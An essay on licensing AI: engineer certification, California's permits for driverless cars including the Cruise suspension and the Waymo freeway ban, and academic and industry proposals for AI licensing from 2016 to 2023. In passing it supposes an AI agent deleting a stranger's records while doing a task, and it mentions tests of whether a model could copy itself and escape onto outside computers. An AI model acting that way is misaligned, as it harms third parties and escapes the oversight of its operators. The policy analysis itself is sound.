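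The COVID-19 pandemic provided evidence that some of the worst practices in AI are already well known. Developers built hundreds of AI tools for problems such as diagnosing the disease, some in four weeks or less. Sharma cites a review that examined 62 models for diagnosing patients or predicting how they would fare and found none fit for clinical use. Reviewers traced failures to basic errors in training or testing, but hospitals were already using some of the tools on patients. An examination could test whether a candidate recognizes such errors. AI may suit this kind of examination better than conventional software does because, as Choi points out, builders can measure a model's errors more easily and have fewer design choices to make.

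Recognizing a badly tested medical model is much easier than predicting whether an agent will delete a stranger's records. Low error on test questions would not be enough to predict this, because the agent may meet situations that nobody thought to test. An examination could cover known hazards, but passing it would be little evidence that a practitioner could handle unfamiliar ones. The material would also date quickly. Sharma notes that cleaning the training data was once the standard remedy for bias and that experts no longer consider it enough. A license would therefore need regular renewal with new tests, unlike the lifelong engineering licenses that most states issued in the 1990s.

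### Who answers for a team's model

Hundreds of people may contribute to a large model, and Mittelstadt warns that it is rarely possible to trace a problem to one of them. Perhaps no single person fully understands the system. Developers may also never learn how their decisions affected people, and he cites research suggesting that professionals behave less ethically when their potential victims are distant.

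Sharma would make the person who gives final approval responsible for everything from data collection to testing. She bases this rule on a decision about the 1981 walkway collapse at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague in charge of that part would catch any mistake. He argued that each engineer answered only for their own work, but the conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that whoever seals the final design is responsible for all of its structural elements.

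An AI engineer cannot work out everything a trained network will do by inspecting it, whereas a structural engineer can have someone recalculate whether a walkway will hold. A fairer duty would cover what the approver can check: where the data came from, which tests the team ran, what those tests found, and whether a colleague's objection remained unanswered. Good records would make these checks possible. They would also help victims show where the work went wrong, which Sharma counts as an advantage of professional standards.

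Harmful behavior can also emerge in training without anyone designing it. People still decide to train the model, choose its data and release it, and a licensing board can punish carelessness in those decisions. But if the engineer followed accepted practice and the model did something nobody expected, a malpractice standard would usually protect the engineer. The victim would then need a claim against the company, which strict liability would provide.

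*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) considers what a professional credential certifies when an AI system did the work. Among other options, it suggests making credential holders strictly liable for the AI-produced work they sign, even if they were not careless. It also suggests certifying how a person and an AI system work together, or having auditors check that process, instead of certifying everything the person does. These proposals concern professionals who use AI, but the same problem arises when an engineer approves code that a model wrote.

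Strict liability for the signer would give victims a named person to sue, but that person could seldom pay for a large loss. Sharma expects employers to buy malpractice insurance for their engineers, as hospitals do for doctors, which would compensate victims up to the policy limit. The insurance would also give managers a reason not to push engineers into breaking the rules.

A personal license cannot replace duties on the company, because the company could still use its signer as a scapegoat. Mittelstadt warns that focusing on unethical individuals distracts from the business decisions that constrain them. If directors set an impossible deadline and one engineer loses their license, the next engineer faces the same deadline. BCS would partly address this objection by having chief executives and directors share accountability when they make decisions about the use and funding of AI.

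### Grounds to refuse an order

The best argument for a personal license is that it would give an engineer a personal reason to refuse when a manager orders them to skip a safety test. Without a license, refusing may get the engineer fired, while obeying usually carries no penalty. With one, obeying could end their career, and they could tell the manager so without claiming to be more virtuous than anyone else. Any licensed replacement would face the same risk. Sharma compares this with a hospital, which cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if their care would be substandard.

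Engineers face this kind of pressure. McNamara and colleagues recount that Volkswagen's software engineers objected to the cheating software but did not take their concerns to the authorities. In a BCS survey reported by Tech Monitor, 13% of respondents said their employers had threatened them with discipline or dismissal if they reported ethical concerns about AI, though the survey doesn't establish how often the concerns were justified.

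A license protects an engineer who refuses an order only if it is compulsory. If certification is voluntary, the manager can give the work to someone without a certificate. The ten-year industry bans proposed for individuals in 2026 could put careers at risk without a licensing system, but they would not establish who was competent in the first place.

The threat of revocation must also be credible. Suppose refusing an order would cost an engineer $200,000 in lost pay, and losing the license would cost $4 million in future earnings. If obeying carries a one-in-fifty chance of revocation, the expected loss is $80,000, so the engineer is financially better off obeying. Refusing becomes the better financial choice only if the chance exceeds one in twenty. An underfunded board is unlikely to catch that many violations inside private companies, so engineers would also need protection from dismissal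 and a safe way to report what they were told to do.

Even a credible threat works best where the profession has a clear rule. Sharma's example is a rule against releasing highly capable models as open source, which would allow Meta's engineers to refuse to take part in such a release. But if respected engineers disagreed about whether the release was safe, the malpractice standard would allow either view. Meta could then look for a license holder who sincerely thought it was safe, and that engineer could approve it without risking their license.

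## Permits for driverless cars, 2012 to 2026

California requires companies to have a permit to run driverless cars on its roads, and it has taken such permits away. The permits mostly protect third parties such as pedestrians, road crews and other drivers. The manufacturer, which is responsible for the driving system, holds the permit, so there is no gap like the industry exemption in the licensing of engineers. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise were manufacturers that also ran the cars.

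California's legislature allowed testing on public roads in 2012 and left the details to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the testing rules, bars anyone from operating a vehicle in autonomous mode on public roads except as the law and regulations allow.

### From test driver to paying passengers

The DMV's first rules, in 2014, covered testing with a trained driver behind the wheel. In April 2018 the DMV began to allow testing with nobody at the wheel, and deployment, which means offering the cars to the public or using them commercially. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, reports that 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver. Six have received a permit to test without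 one, and three to deploy driverless cars.

Since April 2026, California has required companies to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before they can apply to deploy driverless cars, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. An American motorist drives 50,000 miles in about four years, and most can go that long without injuring anyone. A fleet could therefore meet the mileage requirement and still be much more dangerous than human drivers.

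The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its hardware, software and operations are safe. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets the agency consult outside experts about the safety case. The DMV approves the application only if it is satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk of death or injury. The lack of a building code for software, which troubled ACM, matters less when each company has to argue that its own design is safe, but the DMV still has to know enough to spot a bad argument.

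Approval covers only the conditions described in the application, such as areas, types of road and hours of the day. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. The company must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside that domain. It needs new approval to add an area or type of road, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's new rules leave the commission's separate requirements unchanged. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the commission to reject citywide commercial service by Waymo, citing 911 calls about driverless cars blocking traffic. That August the commission let Waymo and Cruise expand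 anyway. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the San Francisco City Attorney complained that the two agencies had overlapping jurisdiction and said the city had wanted safety requirements in place before any expansion.

### Insurance, reports and suspension

Permit holders must be able to pay the people their cars injure. The first testing rules required $5 million in insurance against injury, death or property damage (Autoblog, 2014). A company deploying its cars must meet a separate financial requirement, which it can do with insurance, a surety bond or proof that it can insure itself. With a bond, another firm pays if the company fails to pay a court judgment. Self-insurance gives victims less protection if the company goes bankrupt. Five million dollars would cover most single crashes, so this condition largely solves the judgment-proof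 problem for cars, but it would do little about the $50 billion disaster in the worked example.

Before 2026, a company had to report crashes to the DMV only for cars it was testing, although federal rules required reports for deployed cars too. The DMV now requires crash reports for both, and would still require them if the federal requirement ended. Companies with deployed cars must also file quarterly reports on miles driven, system failures, and cars that stopped in a traffic lane and needed a person to move them. The DMV had previously learned of these stops from the news and social media. Each car must record its sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years.

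The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit with 30 days' notice if, for example, a company lets its insurance lapse, gives the agency misleading information or ignores a request for information. It can act immediately if the company has misrepresented the safety of its system or if the cars pose an "imminent hazard." The company can demand a hearing within 21 days, but an immediate suspension stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director or a member of the agency's staff conducts the hearing, so the first review is not independent.

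### The Cruise suspension

Before 2023, the DMV had taken a permit from only one company, Pony.ai, after one of its test cars hit a center divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Federal investigators found that rounding errors had shut down the car's driving system less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. By late 2022 the DMV had reinstated the permit on condition that a safety driver ride in the car.

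The second case involved a serious injury. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and fled. She fell into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met with the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day and showed them video of the crash. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video, and received it on October 13. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023) reports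 that Cruise denied withholding any footage.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. It gave two reasons: the car's second movement suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was hurt, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information by leaving that movement out. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but police could impound any car Cruise operated under a suspended permit. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension.

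The second ground, concealment, matters for any scheme that relies on companies to report their own accidents. If a company could lose its permit only for the crash itself, it would have a strong reason to hide how bad the crash was. Punishing concealment removes that reason only if the regulator is likely to find out. The DMV found out because someone else in government knew more than it did, and it may not find out when an accident has no witnesses.

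In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay three penalties over its incomplete accounts of the crash: $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to NHTSA. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of GM.

Losing the permits did more damage. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver in California. GM announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, and by February 2025 it was clear that the passenger service would not return. The DMV only suspended the permit, though the Assembly's paper describes it as revoked, and the suspension was still in force when the business ended. It is still hard to say how much of the collapse the suspension caused. Cruise also ran cars in Texas, Arizona and Florida, where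 the order did not apply, and GM could have kept funding Cruise while it tried to satisfy the DMV.

The suspension did not compensate the injured woman, but she could identify the company whose car had dragged her, and that company was required to be able to pay. The human driver who hit her first had fled, an example of the disappearing defendant described in the theory of lawsuits.

### Partial restrictions and tickets for empty cars

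The DMV had worried about Cruise before the October crash. In August 2023, days after the Public Utilities Commission approved round-the-clock commercial service, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. The rules allowed the DMV only to suspend or revoke the permit. Both options seemed too drastic, so the DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

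The DMV published draft changes in August 2024, formally proposed them in April 2025, and adopted them on April 28, 2026, after two rounds of revision. It can now order a company to shrink its fleet, run shorter hours, avoid certain roads or weather, or put a person back in the car. A regulator whose only penalty is severe may hesitate to use it, and smaller penalties let the regulator act sooner.

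Since July 1, 2026, the new rules have also let police officers issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the manufacturer when a car has no driver to cite. The notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, the license plate, and confirmation that the car was driving itself. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent because the car might have hurt someone. If the officer does not stop the car, the police send copies to the company and the DMV.

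The notice carries no set fine. A human driver who gets enough tickets loses their license, but according to the Assembly's paper, it is unclear what the DMV would do with a notice, if anything. After a traffic stop, the DMV also depends on the company to forward the evidence against itself. Once the DMV has a notice, the rules let it demand video and sensor data, which would make an edited account like the one Cruise gave easier to catch.

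Separate rules protect firefighters and police. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must now answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. If officials declare an area closed, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

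### The Waymo freeway ban

On November 11, 2026, the DMV used its power to impose a partial restriction, barring Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. On November 5, three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The order covers both deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026), but Waymo can still carry passengers on other streets.

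The California DMV has banned Waymo's robotaxis from freeways until the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempts to fix the fault. Waymo had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June.

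Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the Route 101 incidents. The DMV therefore acted on a near miss, over which the road crew could not have sued without an injury. The ban also appears to have influenced Waymo outside California. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company stopped commercial freeway rides in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo soon filed two more recalls, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other followed a collision involving an officer directing traffic.

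Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). If that figure is right, suspending the whole service could have led to more injuries by moving passengers into human-driven cars. The freeway ban limits that risk because it covers only the roads where the DMV had seen the danger.

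### What carries over to software agents

Several parts of this system would suit agents. An operator could test an agent under close supervision before letting it work alone. The operator's permit could list the tools and accounts the agent may use, and the operator would need approval to add more, much as Waymo needs approval for a new type of road. Activity logs could serve the same purpose as a car's crash recorder. A staffed emergency line would help a shopkeeper who is watching an agent delete customer records, if the shopkeeper could find out whom to call.

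Driverless cars in a fleet, like copies of an AI agent, are likely to share the same faults. When a human driver makes a mistake, the state suspends only that person's license, because other drivers do not share that person's faults. Every Cruise car ran similar software, so one car's response to an injured pedestrian was evidence of how the others would respond. The same reasoning would justify suspending an operator's permit to run any copy of an agent after one copy caused serious harm.

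Cars are much easier to count than agents, though. Each one has a license plate, and companies report how far they drive. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) cites a state dashboard on which Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes reported in 2026 by November 19. That count is hard to interpret alone because Waymo runs most of the state's driverless cars. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) divided crashes by miles driven and found that Waymo's crash rate was falling. Agents have no agreed equivalent of a mile. An operator can run a thousand copies of an agent for an afternoon and then delete them, and people outside the company may never know how many there were.

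The DMV can also rely on an existing traffic code, which police officers already know, and officers can see a car run a red light. By contrast, an agent that logs in to a company's database may look exactly like an employee doing the same, and whether it had permission may depend on a contract that no officer has read.

Responsibility is also harder to assign for AI agents. When a manufacturer sells a self-driving car, the manufacturer keeps the permit, and the buyer cannot lawfully use the self-driving feature once the state suspends that permit. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers could cut off customers in a similar way. But downloaded copies would keep running, and police could not impound them as they can a car.

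California's authority also ends at the state line. This matters more for agents than for cars, because an agent running on a server in Arizona can delete a San Francisco shop's records, whereas a car has to be in California to hit someone there. If California suspended an agent operator's permit, it would also have to stop the operator from reaching Californians from outside the state.

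## From an FDA for algorithms to licenses for frontier developers, 2016 to 2023

While California's permits cover one kind of machine in one state, legal scholars from 2016 proposed rules for many kinds of dangerous AI systems. Their schemes would examine the system or the company selling it, not the engineers who built it. In 2023, leaders of large AI companies also asked Congress for licenses, but only for frontier developers, including their own companies.

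### A certificate that limits liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposed a federal agency that would test AI systems and certify those it found safe, but could not ban the others. Scherer, a practicing lawyer who had posted a first version in May 2015, thought a power to ban systems would stifle innovation. He also thought AI was unusually hard to control in advance, because a project needs little physical infrastructure and people in several countries can write parts of it without coordinating. Regulators might not learn about a system until it was in use.

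Developers would apply for certificates to reduce their liability. Anyone hurt by a certified system would have to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. The makers, sellers and operators of an uncertified system would be strictly liable. Their liability would be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full loss from any one of them, and that company would then have to recover the others' shares.

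An applicant would give the agency its complete source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. Before applying, developers could test without strict liability in a closed environment, which might mean keeping the system off networked computers. The agency could certify a system for some settings only. A developer could lose its protection if, for example, it sold the system to a distributor without forbidding the distributor to modify it. If the system later hurt someone, a court would decide whether it still matched the certified design.

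The certificate is voluntary, so only companies with enough to lose in court have a reason to seek it. The firm in the earlier example would pay only $20 million on average under strict liability, because its assets are limited. If the agency required the $100 million precaution, the firm would save $80 million by staying uncertified. Joint liability would help if the firm sold through a much richer distributor, because victims could collect from the distributor, giving it a good reason to refuse uncertified systems. A firm that sold directly to customers would not face that pressure.

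Scherer also wanted a public fund for victims who won a negligence case over a certified system but found that every responsible company was insolvent. Victims of an insolvent company that never applied for certification would get nothing from it, although they probably need a fund most. Certification also makes it harder for third parties to win compensation, since a certified system can injure someone without anybody having been negligent. Third parties are better off only if the agency's tests prevent enough injuries to make up for this.

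Ball (2025) later suggested the same bargain for frontier developers. Private bodies would certify developers who opt in, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that a similar California bill, SB 813, did not pass in that year's session.

### Approval before sale

Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed a federal agency that could keep an algorithm off the market. The agency would be modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines. Tutt had published an early version on a law blog in March 2016, after a Google self-driving car struck a bus and the company's engineers were unsure how much the car was at fault. He was a lawyer at the Justice Department, writing in a personal capacity.

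He expected three difficulties when machine learning systems hurt people. Courts have a workable idea of what makes a person negligent, but not of what would make an algorithm negligent. It may be impossible to tell whether a hiring system rejected someone because of a bug, biased training data or chance. And several companies may have changed the original code in turn. He therefore expected lawsuits to correct mistakes too slowly, especially rare ones with grave results.

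Tutt's agency would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they were, and leave most of them alone. The most dangerous would need approval for a particular use. The agency might approve a driving system for highways only, for example, and penalize a company that sold it for city streets. The agency could also set performance standards. Tutt's sample standard for a driverless car, based on American road deaths in 2012, is fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, with 95% statistical confidence.

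To show with 95% confidence that it met that standard, a fleet would have to drive about 265 million miles without a fatal accident, assuming such accidents happen independently at a constant rate. California now requires 100,000 test miles before a company can apply to deploy its cars. Tutt expected the agency to work with applicants on studies that would satisfy it, which might include simulation. Still, the example shows how hard it is to prove in advance that a rare disaster will stay rare, even for a product with an agreed measure of harm.

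Tutt used the FDA's history to argue that such an agency could work. In 1937, a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze, without testing whether the mixture was toxic. More than 100 people died. The next year Congress gave the FDA power to review new drugs before sale. In 1960, the FDA held up a manufacturer's application to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects.

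The thalidomide case also exposed a gap in the 1938 law. Doctors could give patients an unapproved drug as long as they called it an experiment, and the manufacturer had already distributed tens of thousands of doses this way. A rule that applies only when an AI system goes on sale would have the same gap. A developer could run a powerful agent as a test on an internet-connected computer for months before seeking approval.

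The comparison with medicine is weaker when an AI system can harm third parties. When the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects, both usually fall on the same patient, who can also refuse to take it. A trading algorithm or an agent may benefit its owner while harming someone else. An agency that approved AI systems because their benefits exceeded their risks might approve one that left everyone except its owner worse off, so it would need a separate test for harm to third parties.

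### Unlawful until justified

Tutt would have let most algorithms go on sale. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, argued, as they had in a 2022 paper, that every high-risk system should be unlawful until its provider justifies it. They used the definition of high risk in the European Union's draft AI Act, which covered uses such as hiring, education, policing and border control.

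The provider would have to show that its system was secure, accurate, appropriate, free of discrimination and open to correction. An employer's hiring system, for example, should not collect applicants' religion or sexual orientation, because choosing the best candidate does not require them. Malgieri and Pasquale wanted regulators to publish the justification or a summary of it. The draft AI Act also required an assessment before sale, but not its publication.

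A license would cover particular uses. Malgieri and Pasquale thought a government might reasonably license facial recognition to find terrorists but not to ticket speeding drivers. They also discussed a study of people who searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease, and whose mouse movements had shown distinctive tremors six months earlier. A hospital could get a license to use this pattern for early diagnosis, but a company that wanted to turn such people away could not.

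This proposal gives more weight to third parties than Tutt's does. It points out that asking users for consent does not protect someone who enters another person's car, home or office, where AI may be watching. A user's consent can even make things worse for others, since a buyer might choose a driverless car that protects its passengers by swerving into a crowd.

Malgieri and Pasquale would use audits and license renewals to catch companies that broke their promises. They also argue that refusing a license at the start is kinder than banning a product later. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered restrictions on ChatGPT and on Replika, a companion chatbot, and some users were distressed to lose them. But a license prevents this distress only if the fault shows up before release, because revoking a popular product's license after three years would upset just as many people.

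Malgieri and Pasquale's licensing scheme could begin with the largest companies, perhaps those whose systems affect more than a million people. They favored lighter duties for small firms over an exemption, because a start-up that scores students could also do serious harm. License fees could pay for the regulator. Malgieri and Pasquale left the detailed grounds for refusing a license to later work, so it is hard to predict what the scheme would keep off the market.

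### The frontier proposals of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Congress began to consider licenses for general-purpose models. On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would "form a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities." Under his proposal, the agency could revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards, while smaller companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need a license. He also wanted independent audits and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers.

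In his written testimony, Altman proposed licensing both the development and the release of powerful models, which included a form of pre-release approval. He proposed no new remedy for people injured by a licensed model. When Senator Josh Hawley suggested simply letting them sue, Altman replied that he thought they already could. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI.

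Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published *Governing AI* (2023), a blueprint with two kinds of license. One was for developers of highly capable models, who would have to notify the government before large training runs, assess the risks and have outside experts test the model before release. The other was for operators of the data centers where these models run, who would have to protect the models from theft and know who their customers were. Licensed models could run only in licensed data centers.

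The second license would give a regulator something physical to inspect and, if necessary, shut down. It would also help Microsoft, which rents out data centers and could afford to comply. The blueprint also proposed labels on AI-generated content and emergency brakes on AI systems that control infrastructure such as the power grid.

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the reasoning behind such licenses. Its authors included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as academics. The paper identified three problems with frontier models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to stop a released model from causing harm, and capabilities spread quickly once somebody has built them. It argued that government therefore needs to act before release, and perhaps before training. It suggested a compute threshold of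 10^26 FLOP as one simple way to identify models that might be dangerous.

The paper was more cautious about licenses than Altman had been. It proposed starting with safety standards, along with registration and reporting so that the government could see what developers were doing. A supervisory authority could then enforce the standards. The paper reserved licensing for activities with a risk of large-scale harm that weaker measures could not control, and said that licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023.

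Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the May hearing, published a one-page framework for a law in September. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep the license, a company would have to maintain programs for testing, risk management, data governance and reporting accidents. The framework also called for a public database of serious incidents and a right for injured people to sue, which made it the only one of the four frontier proposals to address prevention, notice and compensation together.

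Senator John Thune, a Republican, was preparing a rival bill. Axios' *Thune readies AI certification bill* (2023) reports that companies would test their own systems for uses such as criminal justice and certify that they met government standards. Thune's office thought licenses would create bottlenecks in the federal government. Self-certification is faster, but a company with a dangerous product would be judging itself, and the regulator would have to find a false certificate after the product was in use.

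The schemes answer the three questions as follows.

| Scheme | Who needs permission | What puts it at risk | What it offers third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer | Nobody, though going without a certificate brings strict liability | Letting distributors modify the system, for example | Prevention, and a fund for some victims of certified systems |
| Tutt | Sellers of dangerous algorithms | Sale for an unapproved use brings penalties | Mostly prevention |
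| Malgieri and Pasquale | Providers of high-risk systems | Failing an audit or renewal | Prevention and a public justification |
| Altman | Developers above a capability threshold | Breaking safety standards | Prevention |
| Microsoft | Developers of highly capable models, and data center operators | Failing to test models, secure them or check customers | Prevention and labels on AI content |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Frontier developers, if weaker measures fail | Breaking safety standards | Prevention |
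| Blumenthal and Hawley | Developers of advanced general-purpose or high-risk models | Neglecting testing, risk management or accident reports | Prevention, an incident database and a right to sue |

### Capture and concentrated power

Many critics distrusted the frontier proposals because large AI companies supported them. They feared regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warns that an FDA for AI could create opportunities for capture, lead to "check-box certification," and distract from the enforcement powers agencies already have.

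A license can protect established companies even if the regulator is honest. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year, which is a minor expense for a company that spends $1 billion on training but could ruin a challenger with $50 million in the bank. A compute threshold exempts the challenger while it is small, then imposes the cost just as it becomes a serious competitor.

Tutt conceded that a powerful central agency could be captured but thought the likely alternative was incoherence and inaction. Lobbyists can capture state legislatures too, and consumer groups struggle to oppose them in fifty states at once. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff, which would reduce the risk of capture but wouldn't give the regulator a source of expertise outside the industry. I think the capture argument is a good reason to keep companies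 from writing their own license conditions, but a weaker reason to have no conditions.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning teaching group fast.ai, replied to *Frontier AI Regulation* in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that strict licensing would give only a few companies and governments full access to the most powerful models, while everyone else would get a restricted version or none. Howard thought this could be more dangerous than wide access, because society would have no way to check the people in control. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave development open.

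Frontier models cost so much to train that few companies would build them even if no license were required. Licensing might therefore make the industry only slightly more concentrated, and a regulator could use license conditions to restrain the companies that already dominate it. Regulating how models are used is a poor substitute for licensing developers when nobody intends the harm, as when an agent deletes a stranger's records while doing a task for its user. The user has committed no obvious offense, and the best chance to prevent the damage may have been during training.

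Concentration also makes the threat of revocation less credible. If hospitals, banks and the government relied on one developer's model, a regulator would hesitate to shut it down, however badly the developer had behaved. California's DMV hesitated to suspend Cruise in August 2023, although Cruise ran only a small fleet of taxis. A frontier license would also need smaller penalties, such as a ban on new training runs that allowed existing services to continue.

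### Cheaper training and open models

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), two Princeton computer scientists, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing could not stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The cost of training a model to any given level of capability keeps falling, so more and more people could evade the rule. They also thought that relying on a few licensed models would create new risks, because a security flaw in one model would affect everyone who used it. They preferred to strengthen society's defenses against misuse.

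A fixed compute threshold stops covering a dangerous capability once developers can reproduce it with less computation. Suppose the capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for a license, and the computation needed to reproduce it halves every year. After three years, a developer needs only 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of the threshold, and can build the model without a license. The regulator can lower the threshold by the same factor, but it then has to supervise many more companies, most of which are not building anything new.

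Open-weight models make licensing harder. Anyone can download such a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and run it without asking the developer. By mid-2023 people were already sharing copies of LLaMA, which Meta had meant to give only to approved researchers. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta that June to ask how it had assessed the risks.

Open models' lag behind closed ones gives a rough idea of how long a frontier license could hold a capability back. In September 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, 58 points on its Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, had scored 53 earlier that month. According to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026), Xiaomi said its best open-weight model scored 46.3, ahead of two other Chinese models at 45 and 44.

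These points do not convert directly into months. Using a different index, the research institute Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The 12-point gap suggests that closed models still had a clear lead in September 2026, but the gap in a particular dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, may be larger or smaller.

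The evidence supports part of the feasibility objection. An American license could delay the spread of a dangerous capability but probably not prevent it. A delay can still be useful if software companies use it to fix the flaws a new model can exploit. It is much less useful if nobody prepares, or if there is no good defense against the danger.

Large companies with many chips, such as Xiaomi, built the leading open models. A government can identify and license companies like these, so the evidence does not show that frontier training has become too cheap to control. But the companies in this comparison are Chinese. The United States could restrict American businesses' use of their models, but it could not make a Chinese developer apply for permission to train one.

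A license could also end the release of open weights at the frontier. A developer can't monitor or switch off copies on other people's computers, so it could not meet a condition that required either. Microsoft's proposal that licensed models run only in licensed data centers would rule out such releases. Researchers would lose the chance to examine the most powerful models independently, and small companies would have to rent them from their competitors.

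Supporters of licensing reply that releasing weights is irreversible. The developer of a closed model can close the accounts of criminals who misuse it. Once an open model is out, the threat of losing a license can deter only future releases, so most of the protection for third parties has to come from tests before release. A rule that applied only above a high threshold would exempt most open models. But regulators would have to assess the models it covered as others might modify them, because users can remove many safeguards after downloading the weights.

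### Whether a regulator could judge

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues doubted that the government could run a licensing system well. To refuse a license, an official needs a standard for what is safe enough and a reliable test of whether a model meets it. Neither existed for general-purpose models, and the government employed few people with the skills to develop such standards and tests. Guha and colleagues advised policymakers to learn more about the risks first, for example by collecting reports of AI failures.

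In 1999, ACM made the same objection to licensing software engineers. The objection is stronger for frontier models, because a bad test could keep useful systems off the market or give a dangerous one official approval. That approval might make customers less careful and help the developer in court.

Scherer had compared agencies with the courts that would otherwise decide. Judges and juries usually know little about AI, and each side can find an expert witness to support its case. An agency's staff would see many systems and could specialize, so they might know less than the developers but still much more than a jury. This is a fair reply on compensation, but a licensing official has to predict harm, while a court can wait until it has occurred.

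Malgieri and Pasquale propose making the developer prove that its model is safe, which leaves the job of gathering evidence to the party with the best access to it. The regulator can then refuse a license without proving danger, but it still has to recognize a weak argument, as California's DMV must when it reads a company's safety case. If it refuses whenever it is unsure, it will block nearly every new kind of model, and if it trusts the applicant, the license will give little assurance of safety.

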